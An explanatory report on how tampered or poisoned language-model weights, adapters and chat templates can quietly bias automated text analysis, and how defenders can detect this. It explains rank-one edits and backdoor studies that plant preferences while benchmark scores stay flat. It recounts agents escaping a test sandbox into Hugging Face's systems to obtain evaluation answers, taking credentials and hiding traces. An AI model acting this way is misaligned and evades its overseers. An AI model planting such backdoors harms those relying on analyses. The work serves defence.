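# Tampered model weights as a source of systematic bias in automated analysis, and how to detect it

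## What weights, analysis pipelines and systematic bias are

Many organisations use AI language models to process more text than their staff could read, such as customer complaints, medical notes or news coverage. The model labels or scores each item, and someone adds up the results and draws a conclusion from the totals. That conclusion depends on the model, whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers in a file. If someone alters those numbers or replaces the file, the model may keep giving fluent, plausible answers that lean in one direction, without crashing or giving any single answer that looks wrong.

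### Weights and checkpoints

Engineers call those numbers weights. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a weight as a numerical parameter, adjusted during training, that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.

A language model does one thing over and over. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain this by analogy with logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. There the analyst multiplies a handful of predictors by their coefficients, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. A language model does much the same with thousands of features that it computes from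 the text:

P(next token = tᵢ | text) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here h is the list of features, wᵢ is the list of weights for token tᵢ, and wᵢ · h is the sum of their products. The denominator adds up the numerators for every token in the vocabulary, so the probabilities sum to one. Earlier layers of weights produce the features. If the prompt asks whether a student's goal is "specific" or "vague", the label is usually the more probable continuation, which may not be the correct one.

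An analyst can look at a regression coefficient and see what it does, but nobody can read a language model's weights that way, because each behaviour is spread over an enormous number of them. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* calls weight files opaque for this reason, and notes that it is hard to tell a compromised model from a benign one without deep analysis.

Users usually download weights as part of a checkpoint, a saved set of weights with the files needed to run it. Hugging Face, the company behind the main public site for sharing models, describes the usual contents in its documentation. A configuration file specifies the model's structure, including the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The weight files make up most of the download. One example in the documentation has about 16 gigabytes of weights in four files, which is about eight billion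 weights at two bytes each. Another file holds settings for generating text, such as how much randomness to allow. The tokenizer files determine how text is converted into tokens.

The chat template is easier to overlook. A model trained for conversation still only continues a string of tokens, so the template, a small program, converts a list of messages into the format used in training, with markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes two models that share a base model but need different markers, and warns that the wrong ones make performance drastically worse. Hugging Face's *Template writing* explains that templates are written in a language that allows code-like logic. A template can therefore change what reaches the model depending on what a message contains, and checking only the weight files would miss this.

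An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software loads on top of an unchanged base model. Developers like adapters because they take little computing power to train and little space to store. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* mentions one of 6.3 megabytes. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the company's library detects an adapter in a model's folder and attaches it automatically. The running model can therefore behave differently even when the base files are exactly what the publisher, the company or group that trained the model, released.

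The other variation is the compressed copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often eight or four, to save memory. Publishers typically release only the full-precision weights and leave compression to volunteers, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. The most common format for these copies, GGUF, stores the weights, tokenizer and template in one file. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, across roughly 180,000 model repositories. Many organisations must therefore be running files the publisher didn't make.

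The name of the safetensors format, now common for weight files, can also mislead. Safetensors prevents a file from running hidden code when someone loads it, which the older pickle format allows. But it does not prevent malicious behaviour in the model itself, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, so a file that is safe to open can still hold biased weights.

### From documents to a finding

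An analysis pipeline is a sequence of steps in which a model processes many items and an analyst combines its outputs into a conclusion. Fang and colleagues describe one from education research, in which students set study goals in weekly dialogues. Under the scoring rubric, a goal as vague as "Prepare for the tutorial" gets 0, a partly described goal gets 1, and a goal with no vague terms gets 2. The researchers turn the rubric into a prompt, and the model returns a score for each dialogue. Experts score a small set by hand as a check. The researchers then use the model's scores in an ordinary statistical analysis of a question such as whether students with more specific goals perform better, and publish the result.

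In the middle of this chain, the model does the labelling that human annotators used to do. Anyone with access can reread the documents, dispute the rubric and redo the calculations, but they can check the labels only by labelling the items again. Many pipelines also call a model on a provider's servers, so the organisation never holds the checkpoint, and Fang and colleagues warn that such models may change silently.

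*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) replaces human labels with model-made ones and reruns the statistical tests. Readers of a finding don't see the labels behind it, so the paper treats the conclusions as its primary outcome. Fang and colleagues stress that annotation errors can distort a later analysis even when measured accuracy is high, and that the extent depends on the kind of error.

### Random error and systematic bias

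Human and machine annotators both make mistakes. Random errors fall in both directions and tend to average out as more items are annotated, but systematic bias shifts results in one direction, so annotating more items does not remove it.

Suppose a model scores complaints for severity on a scale from 0 to 10, and its scores typically miss the true value by about one point, as often too high as too low. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of complaints, to around 0.1 points with 100 complaints and 0.01 with 10,000. Now suppose a systematic bias also raises every score by 0.2 points. That is too small to notice in any one score, given the random error of about a point. But it raises the average by 0.2 points however many complaints the model scores, and with 10,000 complaints it is twenty times the size of the random error. Collecting more data reduces only the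 random error, so the analyst becomes more confident in an average that is still wrong.

A model that assigns yes-or-no labels can produce a biased total even when its error rate is the same for both categories. Suppose 100 of 1,000 complaints are serious and a model mislabels 10% of each category. It misses 10 of the serious complaints and flags 90 of the trivial ones, so it counts 180 serious complaints, nearly double the true number, even though 90% of its labels are correct.

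Random error can also distort results when an analysis goes beyond a simple average. Fang and colleagues simulated a study in which the true slope between goal specificity and student performance was 0.50. Random error in the specificity scores lowered the estimate to 0.29. When they instead added one point to every score, the estimate was 0.49, the same as with no error.

### Constant bias, conditional bias and backdoors

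That uniform shift is an example of constant bias, which affects all inputs of the kind being analyzed in the same way. It distorts absolute measures, such as the average severity of complaints, but a comparison between two branches of a company can remain accurate because both are shifted by the same amount.

Conditional bias appears only when the input meets some condition, such as naming a certain supplier. If the condition is rare, the bias hardly changes the overall average, but it fully affects any comparison that involves the condition. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a formal result that when annotation error correlates with a variable in the analysis, an uncorrected regression does not converge to the true value as the data grow, however small the average error. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives a clinical example in which a model searches patient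 records for a side effect. If the model's error rate differs between patients on the treatment and patients in the comparison group, the analysis can be wrong.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when some condition, the trigger, occurs; otherwise the model behaves normally. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes triggers ranging from random strings and ordinary phrases to clues in the context, such as signs that a piece of code belongs to the US government. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, so that a tester who happens on only one sees nothing unusual. In document analysis, the trigger may be something the documents already contain, such as a company's name, so the pipeline supplies the trigger in normal use. A backdoor that skews results is a form of conditional bias, though much conditional bias arises without anyone planting it.

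Banerjee and Aarne rank constant ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, arguing that evaluators can find it by prompting repeatedly on politically sensitive topics, whereas a backdoor can stay inactive through the whole evaluation. This seems right for politics, where testers know which topics to try. It is less reassuring for a 0.2-point bias in ratings of complaint severity, which nobody outside the organisation has any reason to test for.

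### Where a bias can come from

A model can be biased without anyone having tampered with it. The most common cause is probably ordinary, unintended flaws in training. Fang and colleagues mention models that consistently score higher than human annotators would, or that do worse on particular linguistic styles or demographic groups because of biases in the training data.

A publisher can also introduce a bias into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a model as having a secret loyalty if its outputs advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The paper mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this behaviour alone does not show whether anyone at the company wanted it.

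Tampering means changing a checkpoint, or replacing it with another, without authorisation at any point between training and use. *Model Manipulation*, a short threat description from the American research institute RAND, lists compromised suppliers, insiders and stolen credentials among the routes. It compares tampering to altering a program's source code and warns that a tampered model may misbehave in ways that are difficult to detect.

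These origins overlap. An employee who secretly alters the weights before release is tampering, but the publisher then releases the altered weights under its own name. An outsider can corrupt a model without touching its weights by planting text on public web pages for a developer to collect as training data. Banerjee and Aarne count such data poisoning among the main ways to subvert a model. In both cases, the file users download is the one the publisher released.

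The origin of a bias is seldom clear from a model's outputs, as a test by the security company CrowdStrike illustrates. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on 50 coding tasks. It ran each task five times with each of 121 background descriptions, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Without trigger words, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the description mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, although the location was irrelevant to the task. The Tibet figure is fairly noisy because each variation accounts for only 250 answers. Stronger evidence that such triggers affect security is that mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

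The conditional bias is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. CrowdStrike ran the raw model with no outside filter and could read its written reasoning, but still said that it lacked the information to explain the pattern. It thought the model was unlikely to have been deliberately trained to write insecure code, and suggested that the pattern might be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political requirements. A deliberate backdoor could have produced the same percentages, because many different histories can lead to weights that produce the same outputs.

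Sometimes a model's outputs give no sign that anything needs explaining. Policy Gradients, a publication on AI policy, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only query the model did not.

### Two questions for a defender

A defender therefore has to check whether the file is the one the publisher released and whether it behaves as it should. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar distinction. They recommend guarding against swapped weights with checksums (short fingerprints computed from a file), signed checkpoints and a verified record of where each checkpoint came from. For corruption introduced through training, they recommend audits of the training data, behavioural tests and analysis of the weights.

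If the publisher's fingerprint is trustworthy, a file that matches it has almost certainly not changed since the publisher computed the fingerprint. A match doesn't rule out earlier problems, such as training flaws, poisoned data or the publisher's own biases. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, since a volunteer's compressed copy will never match the original. The comparison is often difficult to make because, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, few people yet sign their models and no standard procedure for verifying a model exists across platforms.

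Behaviour is a matter of degree. Testing it can in principle catch a bias of any origin, but will miss one that appears only on inputs nobody chose to test. Testers also have to decide how the model should answer. Banerjee and Aarne concede that judgments of political neutrality always contain a subjective element, but for complaints or study goals, the answers of careful people working from a written rubric can usually serve as the standard. A team that finds a bias this way still has to check the weights file to know whether to write to the publisher or call its own security staff.

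## How altered weights can reach a pipeline

A checkpoint usually passes through several organisations and computers before an analyst runs it. The publisher trains the model and uploads it to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Volunteers may convert or compress it, and the analyst's own organisation often keeps a copy on a shared server. Someone could alter or replace the files at any of these points, though the access needed ranges from a free account to administrator rights in a well-guarded data centre. RAND rates the difficulty of manipulating a model as moderate, and says attacks have become easier because public repositories have grown while controls on where a model came from remain weak.

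### The publisher's own systems

To alter weights before release, a person needs write access to the publisher's stored checkpoints after training. Some employees have this access as part of their job, while an outsider would have to break in or steal an employee's credentials. The analyst would see nothing unusual, since the altered file would be the official release.

Publishers sometimes lose control of internal systems. In July 2026, AI agents (models that can run commands and use other software) that OpenAI was testing gained administrator rights over a cluster of computers in its research environment. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report the following month and said it had not affected customer data or how its products worked. Whether such rights would extend to stored weights depends on how a company separates its systems.

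### The hosting hub

A hub serves the same file to everyone, so one alteration there could reach thousands of users. The attacker would need write access to the stored files, either as an employee or as an intruder. The analyst would still download from the correct address and see the publisher's name on the page.

OpenAI's agents unintentionally tested this channel earlier in July, when they got out of an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for about two and a half of those days.

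Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intrusion had given access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, had verified that its published software packages were clean, and was still assessing whether the intrusion affected customer data. On 27 July it published a longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The report's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), said that five datasets of customer content were accessed, all apparently connected with the evaluation, and that no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected.

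The agents reached much more of Hugging Face's systems than the five datasets. OpenAI reported that they ran code on 41 production machines, gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private code repository and proposed the change for inclusion, but it never reached a release. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the July report, confirms the write access to source code but says a review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to the code). That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later account, unless the review counted only changes that remained.

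Hugging Face has better evidence that its software packages were unaltered than it has for the models it hosts. According to noze, the packages matched their expected digests, or fingerprints, which directly tests whether a file has changed. For the models, the company's first disclosure reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The value of that finding depends on how much the investigators could see, and the logs were difficult to read. A simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the agents' traffic. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public information, also reports that the agents tried to remove traces of their work.

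Outside confirmation is limited too. In late July, noze noted that no independent forensic analysis had appeared. The evaluation group METR later published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but judging by its title, it examined the agents' conduct. The finding about public models therefore rests mainly on Hugging Face's own review.

The finding is probably still correct. The agents wanted test answers, and altering other people's models would not have helped them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the July report, as saying that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud systems as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. But this reasoning depends on the intruder's aims, and a different intruder with similar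 access might have wanted to change a popular model. The finding also covers only changes made during the intrusion, not weights that a user altered before uploading them in the normal way.

### Hijacked and look-alike accounts

Someone who obtains a publisher's password or access token can replace the publisher's files without breaking into the hub. The analyst would see the genuine account and perhaps a recent revision, which publishers also make for ordinary reasons. Working credentials are not always hard to find. OpenAI reported that on 10 July one of the agents came across 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on the site and confirmed that the accounts had write access.

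A look-alike account requires even less, since anybody can open an account and give an upload a plausible name. An analyst who read the page carefully would have a fair chance of noticing that the name was slightly different from the expected one. Many people evidently don't read that carefully, or let software choose the download. In autumn 2026 the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese open-weight model. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, according to a Russian news report on the findings, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). That repository contained no model, only a script that used the victim's machine to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers.

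Hugging Face's automatic checks missed that repository. According to Antipov, they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the accompanying Python code would do. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, another 19 repositories appeared within days.

On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published a fake "tuned" version of Meta's Llama model that stole credentials from any machine that loaded it with permission to run the model's own code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the software company JFrog investigated and concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the fake. Five hours later the same account published another model, this time with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found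 no sign of a real victim.

Preventing downloaded models from running their own code would have blocked the fake Qwen2 models. The first fake Llama model had two other ways to run code, through pickle files and its chat template. ThreatRoundup notes that current versions of the common loading software block both by default, but some servers that process templates without a sandbox do not. None of these defences would stop a look-alike model whose weights load normally and produce slightly biased scores.

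### Converted copies and adapters

A volunteer who converts or compresses a model completely controls the resulting file, as does anyone who gets into the volunteer's account. Neither needs access to the publisher. The analyst would see a familiar model name with a format or size added, and would expect the file to differ from the original.

Criminals already use this route. On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, the usual format for compressed copies. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that they had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. There may be fewer victims than the title suggests, because one person can download a file several times. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a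 RAT* (2026), all five models were advertised as "uncensored". People choose such copies because they want a model that refuses less, so they expect someone to have changed its behaviour.

The malicious content was in the files around the weights. Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, had a program for remotely controlling a Windows computer attached after the end of the model data, where the software that runs the model never reads. Their chat templates made the model open each answer with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. In the other three, a phrase in the user's message caused the template to add hidden instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup gives the phrase as "What is", which would come up in normal use.

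A model's files can change while its name stays the same, so it matters when they were downloaded or checked. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account behind the first two models uploaded them on 22 and 24 November and changed their templates on the 26th. Someone who downloaded a model before the change would have had different files from a colleague who downloaded it afterwards, and a check on the day of upload would have found a harmless template. Hugging Face later disabled the five models, though Faisal reports that one copy was still available on Ollama, another distribution site.

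Düzgün's tool, which looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. The tool can also rebuild a clean file, but this leaves the weights unchanged. If one of those models had a bias trained into it, the scan would have missed it and the rebuilt file would still contain it.

An adapter gives its creator similar control. Because software automatically attaches an adapter it finds in the model's folder, anyone who can write to that folder has similar control too. The analyst would see one small extra file that is easy to mistake for part of the normal download.

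### The local store and outside providers

Once an organisation has a good copy of the weights, it usually keeps the file on a shared drive or internal server and loads it from there for months. Any employee with write access can replace the file, and so can an intruder on the network. The analyst would see the same file name and location, so staff who had checked the file only when they downloaded it would have no reason to check again.

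OpenAI's research systems fetched container images (software packaged with everything it needs to run) from an internal store. One of the company's agents put its own image there under the name of a trusted one, so a later request for the trusted image could have returned the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that anything had used the agent's image. An internal store of model weights has the same weakness if users trust whatever it returns under a given name.

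An organisation that pays an outside company to run the model has no weights file to check. The provider's staff, or an intruder in its systems, could alter the weights. The provider could also substitute a different model to save money. The analyst would see only the answers and whatever model name the provider reports.

### The state of the public record

None of these incidents involved altered weights quietly biasing an analysis. The attackers wanted computing power, credentials or control of other people's machines, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers.

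Those aims also made the attackers easier to catch. Mining software has to run on the victim's computer, and stolen credentials have to leave it. The attackers made mistakes too. Antipov reports that Pluto Security discovered the first wave of fake Qwen2 models through backup files left in a test account. JFrog identified the agent behind the fake Llama model because the agent had run its own malware and published its own keys. A pipeline with biased weights still labels every document but gets some labels wrong, which requires no extra program and no connection to an outside server.

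A case of tampering would become public only if someone doubted a finding and traced the problem to the model rather than to the documents or the prompt. They would also need to have kept the exact checkpoint and to show that the bias was not an ordinary flaw from training. The organisation would then have to be willing to announce that its past conclusions were wrong.

A short calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence from a clean record. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that such an attack has happened, and d the probability that it would have become public if it had. If no report exists, the probability falls to:

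P(happened | no report) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. If d is 90%, meaning that nearly all attacks come to light, the absence of reports lowers the probability to about 1%. If d is 5%, it lowers the probability only to about 9.5%. Nobody has measured d for biased weights, but it is surely much closer to 5% than to 90%.

Such attacks may still be rare because they require a specific target. An attacker mining cryptocurrency can profit from infecting any stranger, although Pluto Security estimated that the Qwen2 campaign made only about $5,000. An attacker who wants to bias an analysis has to know which model an organisation uses, get an altered copy into its pipeline and have something to gain from the wrong conclusion. These requirements would put off most criminals, but an organisation has more reason to worry if its conclusions are worth a lot to a particular outsider,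 for example if it ranks suppliers for large contracts.

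## How a change to the weights can bias some outputs and leave the rest alone

A carefully chosen change to a language model's weights can alter how the model responds to one kind of input and barely affect the rest, because of the way a layer combines its inputs with its weights. A random change tends to damage everything a little, since each behaviour depends on a huge number of weights.

### A two-number example

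A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, a list of numbers, k, represents the text so far. The layer multiplies k by a table of weights, the matrix W, and passes on the result, Wk. Real layers do other things too, but matrices like W hold nearly all the weights.

Suppose k has only two numbers. The first measures how strongly a complaint concerns a certain supplier, and the second how strongly it describes damage. Suppose later layers treat the second output number as the complaint's severity. Let the rows of W be (2, 1) and (1, 3). To get each output number, multiply the numbers in a row by the matching numbers in k and add the products. A complaint that only concerns the supplier, k = (1, 0), gives (2, 1), and one that only describes damage, k = (0, 1), gives (1, 3).

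Adding a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0) to W changes its rows to (2, 1) and (0, 3). The supplier complaint now gives (2, 0), so its severity falls from 1 to 0. The damage complaint still gives (1, 3). A complaint about damage caused by this supplier, k = (1, 1), falls in severity from 4 to 3.

The added matrix is rank-one, meaning that it is the product of just two lists, here u = (0, −1) and v = (1, 0). The list v determines which inputs change, and u determines how their outputs change:

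(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + (v · k)u

The number v · k measures how far the input k lies along the direction v. If k is perpendicular to v, this number is zero and the output stays the same.

Only one of the four weights changed in this example because u and v each contain a zero. If they contained no zeros, every weight in W would change, but perpendicular inputs would still give the same output as before. The number of altered weights is therefore a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour has changed.

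### Why side effects occur

Real inputs are seldom exactly perpendicular. A complaint about damage by a rival supplier might have k = (0.3, 1), because the two companies are in the same business and the model represents them in partly similar ways. Its severity falls from 3.3 to 3.0, so the rival gets 30% of the benefit intended for the favoured supplier.

Models have a lot of room to represent unrelated things separately. Meta's Llama 3 8B model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1.6%. But a model's representations are far from random. Texts about two suppliers, two politicians or two medicines have much in common, so a change aimed at one will usually affect the other to some extent.

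A small side effect changes the final answer only when a case is close to the cutoff. If the model labels a complaint serious when its severity exceeds 3.2, a drop of 0.3 changes the label of a complaint rated 3.3 but not of one rated 5.0. Side effects are therefore likely to appear first in borderline cases, where an odd label is easy to miss because careful people also disagree.

### Direct editing and further training

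People change a model's weights in two main ways. Direct editing, usually called knowledge editing, calculates a change to selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Researchers developed it to correct outdated facts without the expense of retraining. Further training adjusts the weights step by step until the model's outputs resemble a large set of examples. If the examples show a bias in one circumstance and ordinary behaviour otherwise, the model can learn to show the bias only in that circumstance.

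*Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares how the two methods change a model's weights. ROME, a well-known editing method, modifies a single matrix containing at most 1% of the weights, while full further training can change all of them. An adapter typically adds about 1% more weights. An edited model has as many weights as the original and runs at the same speed, so a user can't detect the edit from the file size or response time.

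Youssef and colleagues describe editing as precise, with few effects on unrelated facts. The experiments that directly measured side effects had more mixed results.

### What a single edit does

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of editing as a way to cause harm. The researchers planted stereotypes, such as the idea that a poor performer in maths is female, in five models with seven or eight billion weights each. They then asked the models questions that didn't give enough information to answer. For example, a girl and a boy join a maths class, and the model has to say which of them is the poor performer, when the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell.

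Direct editing with ROME usually produced the intended answer to the question it targeted. Llama 3 8B gave the stereotyped answer for 11 of 25 gender stereotypes before editing and 23 after. For race, the number rose from 4 of 27 to all 27. Rewording the question sometimes removed much of the effect. An early version of Mistral 7B went from 3 to 22 stereotyped answers on the original gender questions, but only from 3 to 6 on reworded ones.

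The edits also affected subjects they did not mention. When Chen and colleagues planted a single sentence about gender in Llama 3, biased answers became more common on questions about race, religion and sexual orientation. This is what we would expect if representations overlap, though the experiment did not examine them. The size of this effect depended heavily on the sentence. Across five gender sentences, the racial bias score had a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points with ROME and 21.8 with further training. In the same study, adding text to the prompt without changing the weights had much less effect on general bias.

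Llama 3's scores on tests of general ability barely changed after a biased ROME edit. Its accuracy went from 62.4% to 62.0% on a set of yes-or-no questions, from 35.8% to 35.9% on factual questions, and from 85.0% to 85.4% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Someone who ran only these tests would have seen nothing wrong, even though the model's answers about several social groups had shifted.

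*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) is a larger benchmark of malicious editing. For false facts planted with ROME, it measured how often the model gave the planted answer, how often its answers to related questions matched the planted fact, and how many of its answers to unrelated questions were unchanged by the edit.

| Model | Planted answer, before and after | Related questions, before and after | Unrelated answers preserved |
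|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22% → 99% | 22% → 58% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% → 87% | 26% → 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% → 99% | 22% → 56% | 41% |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the idea of a precise edit, since at least half of the unrelated answers changed. Yet Mao and colleagues also found that general ability hardly changed. Llama 2 7B, an older model, shows the contrast best because they ran both kinds of test on it. After they planted false facts with ROME, only 65% of unrelated answers stayed the same. After biased edits, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell from 59.5% to 58.8%, accuracy on factual questions stayed at 31.7%, and accuracy on sentence pairs rose from 75.5% to 76.1%.

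A likely explanation is that the researchers chose the unrelated questions separately for each edit, so many were close to the altered fact, while the general tests covered every subject. If so, the damage is confined to answers near the edited subject, and a tester has to look there to find it.

The 2026 benchmark's general-ability scores for Llama 3 after biased edits match the 2024 figures to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, so they are almost certainly the same measurements rather than independent evidence. Both studies also report maths scores that seem far too high for such small models (99.6% for Llama 3 8B and 92.3% for Llama 2 7B). This suggests lenient scoring, so the other tests are safer evidence.

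Planted facts had much less influence on answers that required several steps. After editing, Llama 3 could recall every planted fact that Mao and colleagues tested, but the share of multi-step questions whose answers reflected them rose only from 16% to 21%. Rating a complaint or summarising an article depends on many pieces of knowledge, so one edited fact may not change the result much. The large effects measured on ratings come from further training.

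### Preferences planted by training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, gave an early account of a model that favours a person or organisation only when the text mentions them. They trained a model to summarise news articles normally, but to write positive summaries of any article containing a chosen word. When the word appeared, 65% of the model's summaries were positive, compared with 41% of the original model's. When the word was absent, 40% were positive.

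The change barely affected the usual measure of summary quality, which counts the words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. The score fell from 41.7 to 40.2 on articles with the word and rose slightly on the others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov explain that an article has many acceptable summaries, so a model can choose a flattering one and still be accurate. But a yes-or-no label has only one correct value, so if the model answers "trivial" when the correct label is "serious", a person with the right answer can count the error.

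The experiment is old, and its model had only 140 million weights. The increase in positivity varied from 2.5 points on one news collection to 24 on another. The researchers measured positivity with the same automatic classifier they had used to train the bias, which probably overstates the effect.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Mistral 7B to rate answers from 1 to 5, then planted a preference for answers with a hidden mark. In the strongest case, the average rating of marked answers rose from 1.5 to 4.9. An unaltered OpenAI model rated the same answers 1.6, so they hadn't improved. On unmarked answers, the biased rater agreed with OpenAI's model 45% of the time, compared with 42.5% before the tampering.

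This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the test had only 80 prompts and the difference amounts to two answers. The rater also agreed with the reference less than half the time, so it was a poor rater to begin with. In some other versions of the experiment, agreement fell by more than 17 points, enough to make a careful user suspicious. A second experiment in *BadJudge*, which biased a small model that screens text for unsafe content, gives cleaner evidence. The model passed 83% of marked unsafe items as safe, up from 45%, while its accuracy on ordinary items barely changed (92.72% to 92.74%).

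*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements of a preference between real companies. The researchers trained models from scratch on web text that included a small amount of material favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two statements, identical except that the company names were swapped. Clean models preferred the favoured company 52% to 55% of the time. With the largest amount of planted text, this rose to between 71% and 74%, an increase of 19 to 21 points.

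Most of the preference disappeared after instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The remaining increase was 1 to 7 points, and 2.6 points in the largest model. Graf and colleagues used only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The models were also very small, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights.

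Other experiments also found that later training on clean data weakens a planted bias. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained one of their biased summarisers further on ordinary articles, the increase in positive summaries shrank from 24 points to under 4. In *BadJudge*, clean training lowered the biased rating from 4.9 to 2.8, still well above the 1.6 that the answers deserved. An organisation that trains a downloaded model on its own data may therefore unknowingly weaken a bias, but it can't count on removing it. Most organisations run models without further training, so if someone swaps a file on a hub or an internal server after the publisher has finished training, nothing weakens the change.

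All of these planted preferences were in models with at most eight billion weights. Mao and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but only by adding text to the prompt. How large an effect a skilled attacker could achieve in today's largest open-weight models is therefore unknown. There is no obvious reason the mechanism would stop working, since larger models have more directions in which to keep a change separate.

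### Similar shifts that nobody is known to have planted

Ordinary models can have biases as strong as any of these. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real and nine were invented. An unbiased model would have picked the real one about 10% of the time, but the models picked it in all 670 valid trials. Presumably the name appeared often in their training data.

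Names also change how models label text. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive or negative about the person named (*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, 2025). The answers for the same sentence varied with the name. Models tended to favour politicians on the left and judge those on the far right more harshly, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases.

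An analyst can tell whether a model's preference came from ordinary training or from tampering by comparing the model with the publisher's own version. A preference acquired in ordinary training would appear in both.

Conditional shifts also occur in large models. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, far more than any of the deliberately biased models, wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike found broadly the same pattern, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model trained on R1's answers. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Some of these refusals followed written reasoning that contained a detailed plan for the task. No outside filter was running, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

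The size of the effect on code quality is uncertain because CrowdStrike used another language model to judge whether the code was secure. The judge was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also scored, but this figure combines all kinds of prompt. If the judge wrongly marked answers as insecure more often when the code mentioned Tibet or Uyghurs, those errors account for part of the measured gap. They seem unlikely to explain all of it, because in a separate test R1 repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur group with no working login protection, and did much better when asked for a football fan site.

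A shift of this kind can also depend on who hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. R1's answers diverged significantly from the others' on those questions, but not on 100 questions about American politics. The copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not diverge on either set, so testing only that copy would have missed the divergence. The comparison can't show whether a host used different weights, added instructions or filtered the answers.

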